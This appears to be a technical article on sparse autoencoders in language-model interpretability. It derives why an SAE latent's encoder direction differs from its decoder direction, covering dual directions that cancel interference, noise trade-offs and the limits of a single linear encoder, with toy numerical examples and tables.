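# Interference suppression as an explanation for the gap between encoder and decoder directions in sparse autoencoders

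## Encoder and decoder directions, and the claim that interference separates them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites another network's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers use SAEs mostly on language models. At each layer, a language model represents every token of text (a word or a piece of one) as an activation vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Single numbers in that list seldom have a meaning a person could name. The working assumption is that the model represents properties of the text, such as being in French or being legal language, as directions in the space of activations. These properties are called features, and researchers train SAEs to find their directions without knowing the features in advance.

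Each hidden unit, or latent, of an SAE has an encoder direction and a decoder direction. The dot product of the encoder direction with the activation vector, plus a bias, determines how strongly the latent fires. The decoder direction is the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Some early SAEs forced these directions to be the same, but the two usually differ when training doesn't impose this constraint. The standard explanation is that the encoder direction tilts to keep the latent from responding to other features that point in similar directions.

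### The two directions in the equations

In the basic design, an SAE with m latents computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_m d_m

where x is the activation vector, x̂ its reconstruction and z the list of latent activations. Row i of the matrix W is the encoder direction w_i, so latent i takes the dot product w_i · x and adds its bias b_i. The function ReLU then replaces a negative result with zero. Most designs also include a constant vector in the reconstruction, the decoder bias. The number of latents can far exceed the number of dimensions: Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on activation vectors of length 512.

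Training minimises a loss with two parts:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z_1 + z_2 + … + z_m)

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation and so favours solutions in which few latents fire. λ sets the balance between the two. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes how shrinking the encoder weights and enlarging the decoder weights to match lowers the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. The usual remedy is to fix every decoder direction at length 1. Encoder directions can still have any length, so comparisons between w_i and d_i use cosine similarity, which ignores length.

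Two later designs change how a latent switches on. TopK keeps the k largest values of Wx and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models as large as GPT-4. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed JumpReLU, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. They trained it with an L0 penalty, which counts active latents instead of summing their activations.

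None of these losses contains a term that compares w_i with d_i or measures how well the SAE has found the model's own features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats recovery of a specified structure as a separate endpoint from reconstruction and sparsity. Any relation between w_i and d_i is therefore a by-product of training, and a low loss does not show that the relation serves a particular purpose.

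### Overlap, co-activation and interference

The explanation of the gap depends on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. At most n directions can be mutually orthogonal in n dimensions, so features in superposition cannot all be orthogonal. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks use superposition when features are sparse (each absent from most inputs). They trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

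As a smaller example with invented numbers, suppose a model has two dimensions and three features: French text along (1, 0), Spanish text along (0.6, 0.8) and legal language along (0, −1). The overlap of two features is the cosine similarity of their directions, so French has an overlap of 0.6 with Spanish and 0 with legal language. Now suppose we use a latent to detect French by projecting onto the French direction itself.

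| Input | Activation vector | French actually present | Reading along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French novel | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Spanish novel | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.6 |
| French contract | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| Phrase mixing French and Spanish | (1.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1.6 |

The surplus of 0.6 on the Spanish novel and on the mixed phrase is interference, the part of a latent's reading that comes from other features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls the novel's case alternating interference, where one feature is present and the other must not appear to be. It calls the phrase's case simultaneous interference, where both features are present and neither must appear at the wrong strength. For independent features that each occur with probability p, alternating interference grows in proportion to p and simultaneous interference in proportion to p². At p = 0.01, Spanish appears without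 French in about one input in a hundred, and the two appear together in one in ten thousand.

Two features can have overlapping directions without co-activating, meaning being present on the same input, and they can co-activate without overlapping. In this example, French and Spanish overlap although few tokens belong to both languages. French and legal language occur together in every French contract, but legal language adds nothing to the French reading because their directions are orthogonal. Bricken and colleagues found overlap without co-activation in a real model. Their SAE had one latent for digits in base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) and another for other base64 characters, with decoder directions close together. They thought related features were more likely to cluster because they have similar effects on the model's predictions than because they fire together.

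In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) define the effective interference between two latents i and j as the product of their overlap d_i · d_j, the frequency with which both are active, and the average product of their activations when they are. Two latents with a large overlap that never fire together score zero, a case they call unrealized overlap. The score describes how the two latents' contributions combine in the reconstruction, and it is symmetric in i and j. Detection depends instead on the cross-gain w_i · d_j, which measures how strongly feature j contributes to the reading of latent i and need not equal w_j · d_i.

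Even if French and Spanish never occur together, the Spanish novel still gives the French latent a reading of 0.6. If the latent fires on that reading, the French and Spanish latents are co-active even though the features are not. Rare co-activation of features therefore removes simultaneous interference but not alternating interference.

An SAE can also filter interference after the projection, without changing the encoder direction. A bias of −0.6 reduces the French latent's reading on the Spanish novel to zero, but it also lowers the reading on the French novel from 1 to 0.4. Rajamanoharan and colleagues criticize ReLU for this systematic underestimate. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.7 removes the false reading and leaves the true one at 1. TopK with k = 1 does the same, because the Spanish latent's reading of 1 on the Spanish novel exceeds the French latent's 0.6. No threshold can correct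 the reading on the mixed phrase, because French is present there and only the size of the reading is wrong.

These terms have different meanings in different papers. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) defines interference as non-orthogonality itself, which is called overlap here. In vision research, *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) swaps the names of the directions, so its "decoding directions" correspond to the encoder of an SAE and its "encoding directions" to the decoder.

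### From tied to untied weights

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues read each feature back with the transpose of the matrix that stored it, so each feature had only one direction. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) did the same for SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tying the weights so that each w_i equals d_i. They gave three reasons in a footnote: they expected the directions that detect and define a feature to be the same or nearly so, tying halves the memory needed, and it leaves no doubt about which direction to interpret. They saw no loss of performance on the residual stream, the running sum that carries information between a model's layers, but some loss on activations from the MLP layers, the blocks of neurons in between. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) still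 used tied weights, citing the small loss of performance that Cunningham and colleagues had found.

Bricken and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder weights separately on MLP activations, where tying them had given worse results. In an appendix of training advice, they reported that the encoder weights differed from the transpose of the decoder weights and were "cleverly offset to increase representational capacity". When latents had closely related decoder directions, their encoder directions were offset to prevent crosstalk. For example, three latents for different types of base64 string had similar decoder directions. Their encoder directions were also similar but further apart, which helped to distinguish the types of string.

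Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who was outside the team and had replicated its work on another one-layer model, explained the idea conceptually in a comment that accompanied the paper. In his account, the decoder represents a feature by approximating its true direction "regardless of any interference", while the encoder finds the best direction to project onto when detecting the feature. If all the representation directions were orthogonal, projecting onto one of them would return exactly the amount of that feature, so the same direction could be used for detection. In superposition the directions overlap, so the best direction for detecting a feature may differ from the one that represents it.

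For example, suppose the French latent projects onto (1, −0.75) instead of (1, 0). The projection is now 1 for the French novel, 0 for the Spanish novel and 1 for the mixed phrase. This removes both kinds of interference from Spanish and lowers the cosine between the latent's encoder and decoder directions from 1 to 0.8. But with three features in two dimensions, the change also makes legal language interfere with the latent, which it did not do before, with a projection of 0.75.

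The two statements of 2023 had little published evidence behind them. Bricken and colleagues wrote that theory and ablations, experiments that remove a design choice to see what it contributes, supported their changes to the standard autoencoder, but the paper offers intuition and anecdotal evidence for each change rather than rigorous ablations. The passage on untied weights gives the base64 example and no measurement. Nanda reported a median encoder–decoder cosine of 0.5 and took it as evidence that the two directions do different things and should not be tied. The cosine shows that the directions differed in that SAE, but not which way the encoder directions had moved or whether they had moved away from overlapping features in particular.

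Bricken and colleagues also described the encoder's task more broadly. It has to approximate, in one linear step, the sparsest set of directions that adds up to a given vector, which normally takes many steps of computation to find for each input. Untied weights give the encoder more freedom to make that approximation. This description is compatible with crosstalk prevention but is a different claim, because the best one-step approximation would presumably depend on how often each feature occurs and how strong it is, as well as on how much the directions overlap.

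### Why the decoder direction stands for the feature

Each latent has two directions, and most researchers treat the decoder direction as the feature. One reason is that a latent adds its decoder direction to the reconstruction, so that direction is what reaches the rest of the model when someone edits the latent. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) treat the activation as a measure of how much an input uses a latent, and the decoder direction as what the latent represents. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise treats decoder columns as the features' directions and encoder rows as detectors.

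In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask matched latents between SAEs by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, citing Nanda's point that encoder weights serve to minimise interference as well as detecting features. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) makes the same choice for the same reason. Both works adopt the interference account as a premise and don't present it as a finding, so the number of papers that repeat it is a poor guide to how well anyone has tested it.

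The convention has some support as a working rule. Bussmann and Leask found that, for similar latents, decoder cosine correlated strongly with a measure of whether the latents fire on the same inputs, and it takes much less compute. In one pair from two SAEs trained on the language model GPT-2, the decoder cosine was 0.99 and both latents fired strongly on the word "with". But the rule covers only what a latent writes. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that a high cosine does not establish that two latents are active on the same tokens. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a clearer failure in TopK SAEs: a decoder direction can match a known feature while its latent almost never fires on that feature, because other latents have larger activations and fill the k places. A good decoder match therefore does not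 show that the encoder detects the feature well.

### What would show that interference is the cause

A cosine below 1 means only that w_i has some component perpendicular to d_i. Cancelling an overlapping feature produces such a component, but so could an unfinished training run or feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. SAEs also differ in how they are initialised. Gao and colleagues set the initial encoder to the transpose of the decoder, so any gap in their SAEs arose during training. Bricken and colleagues used a standard random initialisation, and two independent random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly orthogonal. If a latent that began that way ends with a cosine of 0.5, training has moved its encoder and decoder directions closer together without fully aligning them.

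In Nanda's replication, encoder and decoder directions differed in a way that interference suppression does not readily explain. More than half of the latents fired extremely rarely, and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction but different decoder directions. Most of them must therefore have had an encoder direction far from their own decoder direction. The shared encoder direction did not stop these latents from firing together, since 95 percent of them fired on one input.

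Conversely, interference can be present without a gap between encoder and decoder directions. Costa and Tolooshams identify four ways an SAE can accommodate interactions between active latents, and only one of them, letting encoder and decoder directions separate, lowers the encoder–decoder cosine. The other three are making the latents' decoder directions more orthogonal, adjusting the biases, and rescaling the encoder weights.

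The interference account predicts that each encoder direction tilts away from the particular features that overlap with its own, so the cross-gains w_i · d_j should be closer to zero than the overlaps d_i · d_j, as when the French latent's response to Spanish fell from 0.6 to 0. A latent without overlapping neighbours should show little gap between its encoder and decoder directions, and forcing the two to be equal should do the most harm where overlaps are large. Testing the account on a trained SAE means working out which encoder directions would result if cancelling overlap were the only thing that moved them, then checking how closely the trained ones match.

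## Deriving the encoder direction that cancels overlapping features

Suppose the activation of a latent should equal the strength of one feature, whatever other features are present. The encoder direction that achieves this can be calculated from the feature directions with linear algebra, as can its cosine with the decoder direction. If the interference account is right, the encoder and decoder directions of a latent in a trained SAE should have this cosine.

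### Two overlapping features

Take French text along d_1 = (1, 0) and Spanish text along d_2 = (0.6, 0.8) again, with an overlap r of 0.6. If an input contains French at strength z_1 and Spanish at strength z_2, its activation vector is x = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2. Projecting x onto the two directions gives

d_1 · x = z_1 + 0.6 z_2

d_2 · x = 0.6 z_1 + z_2

Each projection picks up 0.6 of the other feature. Rescaling d_1 does not help, because it changes the French and Spanish readings in the same proportion. But subtracting 0.6 times the second line from the first eliminates z_2:

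(d_1 − 0.6 d_2) · x = (1 − 0.36) z_1 = 0.64 z_1

Dividing by 0.64 leaves z_1. For a general overlap r, the encoder direction is therefore

w_1 = (d_1 − r d_2) / (1 − r²)

Here that comes to (1, −0.75), the tilted direction from the earlier example. Its length is 1.25, so its cosine with d_1 is 1/1.25 = 0.8. In general, the length is 1/√(1 − r²) and the cosine is √(1 − r²). A single small overlap barely changes the cosine, which is still 0.995 at r = 0.1.

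The same calculation for Spanish gives w_2 = (0, 1.25). The two decoder directions have a cosine of 0.6 and the two encoder directions have a cosine of −0.6, so exact cancellation puts this pair's encoder directions more than 90 degrees apart. The three base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues described, however, had similar encoder directions. If three latents with positive overlaps cancelled one another exactly and did nothing else, at least two of the three pairs of encoder directions would be more than 90 degrees apart. So either the cancellation was partial or the encoder directions shared some further component.

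### Larger sets of features

Now let S be the set of features active on an input, and let D_S be the matrix whose columns are their directions. The activation vector is x = D_S z_S, where z_S lists the strengths. Projecting x onto every direction in S gives

D_Sᵀ x = (D_Sᵀ D_S) z_S

The matrix D_Sᵀ D_S, called the Gram matrix, holds all the overlaps, with 1s on its diagonal. It has an inverse if the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Multiplying both sides by the inverse recovers the strengths, so the encoder directions are the columns of

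W_S = D_S (D_Sᵀ D_S)⁻¹

Each column is the dual direction of its feature, meaning that its dot product is 1 with that feature's decoder direction and 0 with the decoder direction of every other feature in S. Costa and Tolooshams derive the same matrix by minimizing the reconstruction error. With the decoder and the active set fixed, this matrix gives the activations that reconstruct x with the smallest squared error, even when part of x lies outside the span of the active features. They also note that different active sets have different duals, which a single shared encoder can only approximate.

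A feature can change the encoder direction without overlapping with the decoder direction. In the earlier example, legal language pointed along (0, −1), and no direction in two dimensions could cancel both it and Spanish. With a third dimension, legal language can point along (0, −0.75, 0.66), so that its overlap is still 0 with French but is now −0.6 with Spanish. The direction (1, −0.75, 0) cancels Spanish but still has an overlap of 0.56 with legal language. Cancelling both requires (1, −0.75, −0.85), which lowers the cosine with the French direction from 0.8 to 0.66. Predicting a latent's encoder direction therefore requires knowing its neighbours' overlaps with one another as well as its own overlaps with them.

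### The predicted cosine

To find the cosine for any independent set, we split d_i into two perpendicular parts. The part p_i lies in the span of the other features in S (all their weighted sums), and q_i is the remainder. We write R_i² for the squared length of p_i. Since d_i has length 1, q_i has squared length 1 − R_i².

The dual direction has to be perpendicular to every other feature in S. It is also a weighted sum of the directions in S, so it can only point along q_i. The dot product q_i · d_i equals 1 − R_i², and dividing q_i by that number gives a vector that reads 1 on d_i. The cosine between this vector and d_i is the length of q_i:

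cos(w_i, d_i) = √(1 − R_i²)

R_i² is the share of d_i's squared length that the other active features explain, just as R² in regression is the share of variance that the predictors explain. For a real dictionary, we can compute it by inverting the Gram matrix of the active set. The i-th diagonal entry of the inverse is 1/(1 − R_i²), known in statistics as the variance inflation factor.

Engineers derived the same vector for radio receivers. In *Neighbor Discovery in Wireless Networks*, Angelosante, Biglieri and Lops (2007) considered a device that must identify nearby devices while they transmit overlapping signatures at random times. Their interference-cancelling detector for one device is q_i, that device's signature minus its projection onto the span of the other signatures.

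The table applies the formula to several invented sets of active features. The last column gives the length of an encoder vector whose dot product with its own feature's direction is 1.

| Other active features | R_i² | Cosine | Encoder length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, at overlap 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| One, at overlap 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| One, at overlap 0.866 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
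| Twenty, with every pair of features at overlap 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 1.95 |
| Twelve, each at overlap 0.25 and orthogonal to one another | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Thirty-nine random directions in 768 dimensions | 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.03 |

A cosine of 0.5 requires R_i² = 0.75. One neighbour with an overlap of about 0.87 is enough. If a feature and m neighbours all overlap with one another by ρ, then R_i² = mρ²/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), which approaches ρ as m grows, so a large group needs a mutual overlap near 0.75. Each additional neighbour in such a group adds little because it mostly duplicates the others. Mutually orthogonal neighbours add their squared overlaps in full, so twelve with overlaps of 0.25 have the same effect as one at 0.87.

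Chance overlap within an active set is far too small to explain the median cosine of 0.5 that Nanda reported between encoder and decoder directions. The span of k − 1 random directions in n dimensions contains on average a share (k − 1)/n of another random direction's squared length. With 40 active latents in 768 dimensions, that is about 5 percent. If exact cancellation within active sets produced the reported median, then for half of the latents, at least three quarters of the decoder direction's squared length would have to lie in the span of the other active latents' decoder directions.

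The formula also gives the highest cosine compatible with exact cancellation, √(1 − R_i²). When the space has more dimensions than S has features, adding a vector perpendicular to all of S to w_i leaves its responses to those features unchanged, but makes w_i longer and so lowers its cosine with d_i. A trained latent with a cosine above this limit still responds to some of the other features in S, while one with a cosine below it has a component in its encoder direction that cancelling those features does not require.

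### Why co-activation drops out when there is no noise

The formula for W_S contains only directions. It does not depend on how often features fire, or on how often they fire together. The reason is clear from the error that a French detector with encoder direction w makes on a single input:

w · x − z_1 = (w · d_1 − 1) z_1 + (w · d_2) z_2

The dual direction sets both brackets to zero, so the error is zero on every input and no other direction can do better on any mixture of inputs. Frequencies affect only how much error other directions produce. The radio problem has the same property. Angelosante and colleagues give each device its own probability of transmitting and choose the detector that minimises expected interference, but the probabilities do not appear in the solution.

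A noise-free linear detector for French has to cancel Spanish completely to be exact, except in two cases. If Spanish never occurs, there is nothing to cancel. If Spanish always accompanies French at the same strength, every activation vector is a multiple of (1.6, 0.8), and the direction (0.625, 0) reads French perfectly, with a cosine of 1 to French's decoder direction. Cancellation is still necessary when French and Spanish never appear in the same input. The effective interference score of Costa and Tolooshams is zero for latents that never fire together, so it cannot replace the overlap when predicting the dual direction.

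Exact cancellation thus predicts that, for a given set of features to cancel, the gap between encoder and decoder does not depend on how common those features are. If the gap in a trained SAE does vary with how common they are, something else is influencing the encoder, and noise is an obvious candidate.

### What noise changes

Subtracting the overlap makes the detector more sensitive to noise. Suppose x also contains random noise with variance σ² in every direction. In an SAE, this noise can represent whatever part of the activation vector the listed features do not account for. A detector with encoder direction w adds w · noise to its reading, with variance σ² times the squared length of w. Plain projection onto d_1 has length 1, so its noise variance is σ². The French dual direction has length 1.25, which raises the variance to 1.56σ². If the cosine between the dual direction and d_1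 were 0.5, the length would be 2 and the variance 4σ².

The factor is 1/(1 − R_i²), so it grows without limit as a feature approaches the span of the others. *Efficient Detection in Uniform Linear and Planar Arrays MIMO Systems* (2018) describes this weakness in radio receivers with several antennas. The cancelling detector performs as well as the best possible detector when there is no noise, but it performs badly when there is noise and the directions it has to separate are nearly linearly dependent.

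The best linear detector therefore balances leftover interference against amplified noise. Let v_2 be the variance of the Spanish strength, and assume that French and Spanish are uncorrelated and that the bias takes care of their averages. *A design framework for all-digital mmWave massive MIMO with per-antenna nonlinearities* (2019) describes the solution as whitening: the detector shrinks each direction of the input according to how much unwanted variance it carries. In this example, the direction d_2 carries v_2 + σ² and every direction perpendicular to it carries σ². Dividing the two parts of d_1 by these amounts and rescaling gives

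w_1 ∝ d_1 − [v_2 / (v_2 + σ²)] r d_2

The fraction in brackets is how much of the full subtraction is worth making. The results below use v_2 = 1 and r = 0.6.

| Noise variance σ² | Multiple of d_2 subtracted | Cosine with d_1 | Spanish reading relative to French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Very large | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

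When the noise variance is 0.5, the French strength also has a variance of 1, and each detector is scaled to minimize its mean squared error, that error is 0.46 for plain projection, 0.44 for full cancellation and 0.40 for the compromise. If the noise variance exceeds v_2(1 − r²), which is 0.64 here, full cancellation has a larger error than plain projection, which subtracts nothing.

With noise, the best amount to subtract depends on how often a feature occurs. If Spanish appears at strength 1 in one token out of a hundred, its variance is about 0.01, and noise with the same variance is enough to halve the subtraction and raise the cosine to 0.96. Noise therefore weakens the case for cancelling rare features, even those with large overlaps. If French and Spanish tend to occur together, the best detector also subtracts less than it would for uncorrelated features that are equally common,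 because Spanish is then some evidence of French.

For a larger set of uncorrelated features with variance 1, the noise simply adds σ² to the diagonal of the Gram matrix. *Systolic Arrays for Lattice-Reduction-Aided MIMO Detection* (2011) gives the resulting encoder as

Wᵀ = (DᵀD + σ²I)⁻¹ Dᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. As σ² falls to zero, this becomes the matrix of dual directions. *Randomly Spread CDMA* treats the noise level as a dial on the detector: turned to zero it gives full cancellation, and turned up without limit it gives plain projection. A trained encoder that lies between the decoder direction and the dual direction is thus what one would expect from noise, and is not by itself evidence against the interference account.

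### Filters and patterns

The same distinction arises in interpreting classifiers of brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish patterns from filters. A pattern describes how strongly a signal shows up in each measurement channel, while a filter contains the weights that extract the signal from the channels. In an SAE, the decoder direction corresponds to the pattern and the encoder direction to the filter.

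Their simplest example has two channels. The first records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The signal's pattern is (1, 0) because it appears only in the first channel. The filter that recovers it is (1, −1), which subtracts the second channel from the first. Someone who read the filter as a map of the signal would wrongly conclude that the second channel contains it. The filter is a dual direction, so its cosine with the signal's pattern is √(1 − r²), where r is the overlap between the signal's pattern and the heartbeat's. The heartbeat's pattern is (1, 1), so r is 0.71 and the cosine is also 0.71.

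In another of their examples, two classes of data differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, because the second channel helps predict the noise in the first. Its output correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone. The cosine between this filter, (1, 2), and the pattern, (1, 0), is 0.45. So a good detector can have a very different direction from the feature it detects, even when no other feature overlaps with that feature. Any strong variation in a shared direction has the same effect as an overlapping feature.

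Haufe and colleagues show how to get from a filter back to its pattern. For a single filter w, the pattern is proportional to Σ_x w, the covariance between each channel and the filter's output, where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the data. With no noise and uncorrelated features, the formula turns the French latent's encoder direction (1, −0.75) back into a multiple of (1, 0). It also recovers d_1 from the encoder that is best under noise, which subtracts only part of the interference. When features are correlated, the single-filter formula mixes their patterns, so one has to convert all the filters together and divide out the covariances between their outputs.

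To check this on a trained SAE, we can compare the direction of Σ_x w_i with d_i. Agreement would suggest that w_i is close to the best linear detector of d_i for that data. It would not show that the encoder direction cancels overlapping features rather than other correlated variation.

Haufe and colleagues compared recovered patterns and filters with the known true pattern in simulations with 64 channels. The recovered patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern. The filters had correlations of 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76, depending on how the classifier was regularised, and varied much more between datasets. All the filters put large weights on a region with no signal, where a distractor was active.

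The same split appears without an SAE in linear probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examined 150 probes across 25 tasks. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern was almost identical to the difference between the average activations of the two classes, with a median cosine of 0.99. Some of the gap may come from limited data, since retraining a probe on different questions also changed its weights. Across probes, the median cosine between the two least similar versions was 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen for the weights, compared with 0.99 for the patterns.

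The split affects what the directions are good for. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for detecting truthfulness and sentiment with directions for steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change the model's output. They built a continuous family of directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the class averages, Σ_W is the covariance within classes and λ plays the role of the noise variance σ². A small λ gives a filter, and a large λ gives Δμ, the pattern. In three language models, steering favoured directions closer to the pattern than detection did, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The pattern was not always the best steering direction, however. For sentiment, a direction partway along the family steered 27 to 56 percent more strongly, although this advantage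 shrank or vanished when the probes and the steering used matched texts.

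## What one encoder can do when features outnumber dimensions

Dual directions cancel interference exactly, but only among linearly independent features, and an n-dimensional space can hold at most n of those. An SAE usually has many more latents than dimensions. Each input activates a different small group of latents, but each latent has the same encoder direction for every input. The best fixed encoder therefore leaves some interference, and for some sets of overlapping features its directions align exactly with the decoder directions.

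### Why no encoder cancels everything

Suppose each decoder direction matches one feature. Let the columns of D be the m decoder directions and the columns of W be the encoder directions. The entry of WᵀD in row i and column j is the cross-gain w_i · d_j. If every latent cancelled every other feature, WᵀD would be the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The m × m identity matrix has rank m, meaning that none of its rows is a weighted sum of the others. The rank of WᵀD is at most n, because each w_i and d_j has n coordinates. So when m exceeds n, WᵀD cannot be the identity.

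The rank limit also sets a minimum for the interference that remains. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, show that if every latent reads 1 on its own feature, the average squared cross-gain is at least

(m − n) / (n(m − 1))

For French, Spanish and legal language in two dimensions, this bound is 0.25, so the root-mean-square cross-gain is at least 0.5. For 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, it is at least 0.035. A single other feature would then typically cause little interference, but 39 of them active at strength 1 would together typically contribute about 0.22 if their cross-gains had mixed signs. The bound requires each latent to have a gain of 1 on its own feature. Without that condition, shrinking W would make every cross-gain smaller without making the latents more selective. Anyone who compares cross-gains in a trained SAE should therefore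 first divide them by w_i · d_i.

Tilting an encoder away from the decoder directions barely reduces interference if it treats all features alike. Random directions in 768 dimensions have a root-mean-square overlap of 0.036, which is the cross-gain from projecting onto the decoder directions themselves. The best encoder could only lower this to the minimum of 0.035. An encoder can get much less interference from the features that matter for a latent only if it lets in more from the others.

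The dual direction for a feature depends on which other features are active, and these change from input to input. For French, it is (1, −0.75) when Spanish is the other active feature and (1, 0) when legal language is. No single direction gives the correct French value for both the mixed phrase and the French contract and also gives zero for the Spanish novel.

### The amortisation gap

Sparse coding avoids this compromise by solving a separate problem for each input. Given x and D, it searches for the activations z that minimise

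‖x − Dz‖² + λ(|z_1| + |z_2| + … + |z_m|)

An SAE replaces the search with one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinearity, which takes much less compute. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) studies the resulting loss of accuracy. The amortisation gap is the difference between the best activations a fixed encoder can produce and those an unrestricted search would find. It differs from the gap between encoder and decoder directions, because a tied SAE has an encoder–decoder cosine of 1 and can still have a large amortisation gap.

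O'Neill and colleagues prove that an encoder made of a linear map and a ReLU must have an amortisation gap when features outnumber dimensions and any two can occur together, even if sparse coding could recover every strength. The rank limit still applies despite the ReLU. When feature j appears alone, w_i · d_j can be negative, because the ReLU sets latent i to zero. But when feature i appears alone at strength 1, w_i · d_i must equal 1, and when features i and j both appear at strength 1, w_i · d_i + w_i · d_j must also equal 1, so w_i · d_j must be zero. Applying this to every pair makes WᵀD the identity, which is impossible because the rank of WᵀD cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

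JumpReLU and TopK do not escape this argument, because they can select the right latents and still give them the wrong strengths.

The theorem requires exact recovery of every allowed combination of features, so it is compatible with earlier proofs, discussed by O'Neill and colleagues, that similar encoders succeed on most inputs drawn from suitable random distributions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews how many dimensions are needed to recover features when k are active at once. The number grows nearly as k² for a single linear map that must read every combination to a fixed accuracy, but in proportion to k, apart from logarithmic factors, for sparse optimisation. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) treats the k² requirement as a worst case and derives bounds that hold with high probability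 over random inputs. Typical inputs are closer than worst-case ones to what a trained SAE receives.

In simulations with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features per input, O'Neill and colleagues trained encoders to predict the features' true strengths. An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units made predictions whose correlation with the true strengths was about 0.1 higher than an SAE encoder's. When the researchers supplied the true dictionary instead, searching separately for each input gave the best match. The search may have done better partly because the simulated strengths could be negative, and a ReLU cannot return negative numbers.

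*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a smaller effect in a sparsely connected SAE. The comparison method chose active latents in one step, much as the encoder did, and then solved for their strengths by least squares. The two methods agreed on about 82 percent of the active latents, and refitting the strengths improved relative error by 0.024. Errors may be larger on other data, since *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes the gap as largest when features are correlated or form a hierarchy. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that an encoder can have a gap either because its form is too restricted or because training did not find the best solution available to that form.

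An encoder with several steps can suppress interference without separate encoder directions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduces MP-SAE, which projects the input onto all the decoder directions, picks the latent with the largest projection, subtracts that latent's contribution and repeats these steps on what remains. On the Spanish novel, MP-SAE picks Spanish and subtracts it, and nothing remains to activate the French latent. On the mixed phrase, both projections are 1.6, so the first latent it picks gets too high a strength. A single-step encoder cannot subtract anything after finding which latents are active, so any cancellation has to be built into its weights.

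### The best shared linear encoder

To see which compromise is best, suppose first that latent i is purely linear and has to estimate the strength z_i of its feature. We want the w and b that minimise the average of (w · x + b − z_i)² over all inputs. At the minimum, the error must be uncorrelated with every coordinate of x, because otherwise a small change in w would reduce it. This condition gives Cov(x) w_i = Cov(x, z_i), so

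w_i = Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, z_i)

Here Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the activation vectors, and Cov(x, z_i) is the vector of covariances between each coordinate of x and the feature's strength, z_i. The bias accounts for the means of x and z_i.

If the features are uncorrelated, have variances v_1, …, v_m and account for all of x, then

Cov(x) = v_1 d_1 d_1ᵀ + v_2 d_2 d_2ᵀ + … + v_m d_m d_mᵀ

Cov(x, z_i) = v_i d_i

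so w_i points along Cov(x)⁻¹ d_i. The inverse shrinks the parts of d_i that lie in directions where activations vary a lot. When the features are linearly independent and there is no noise, the variances cancel and the formula gives the dual direction again. Adding noise to Cov(x) gives the partial subtraction derived earlier for French and Spanish.

The table shows the result for the three features in two dimensions, assuming that they are uncorrelated and each have variance 1.

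| Latent | Overlaps with the others | Best shared encoder | Cosine with decoder | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
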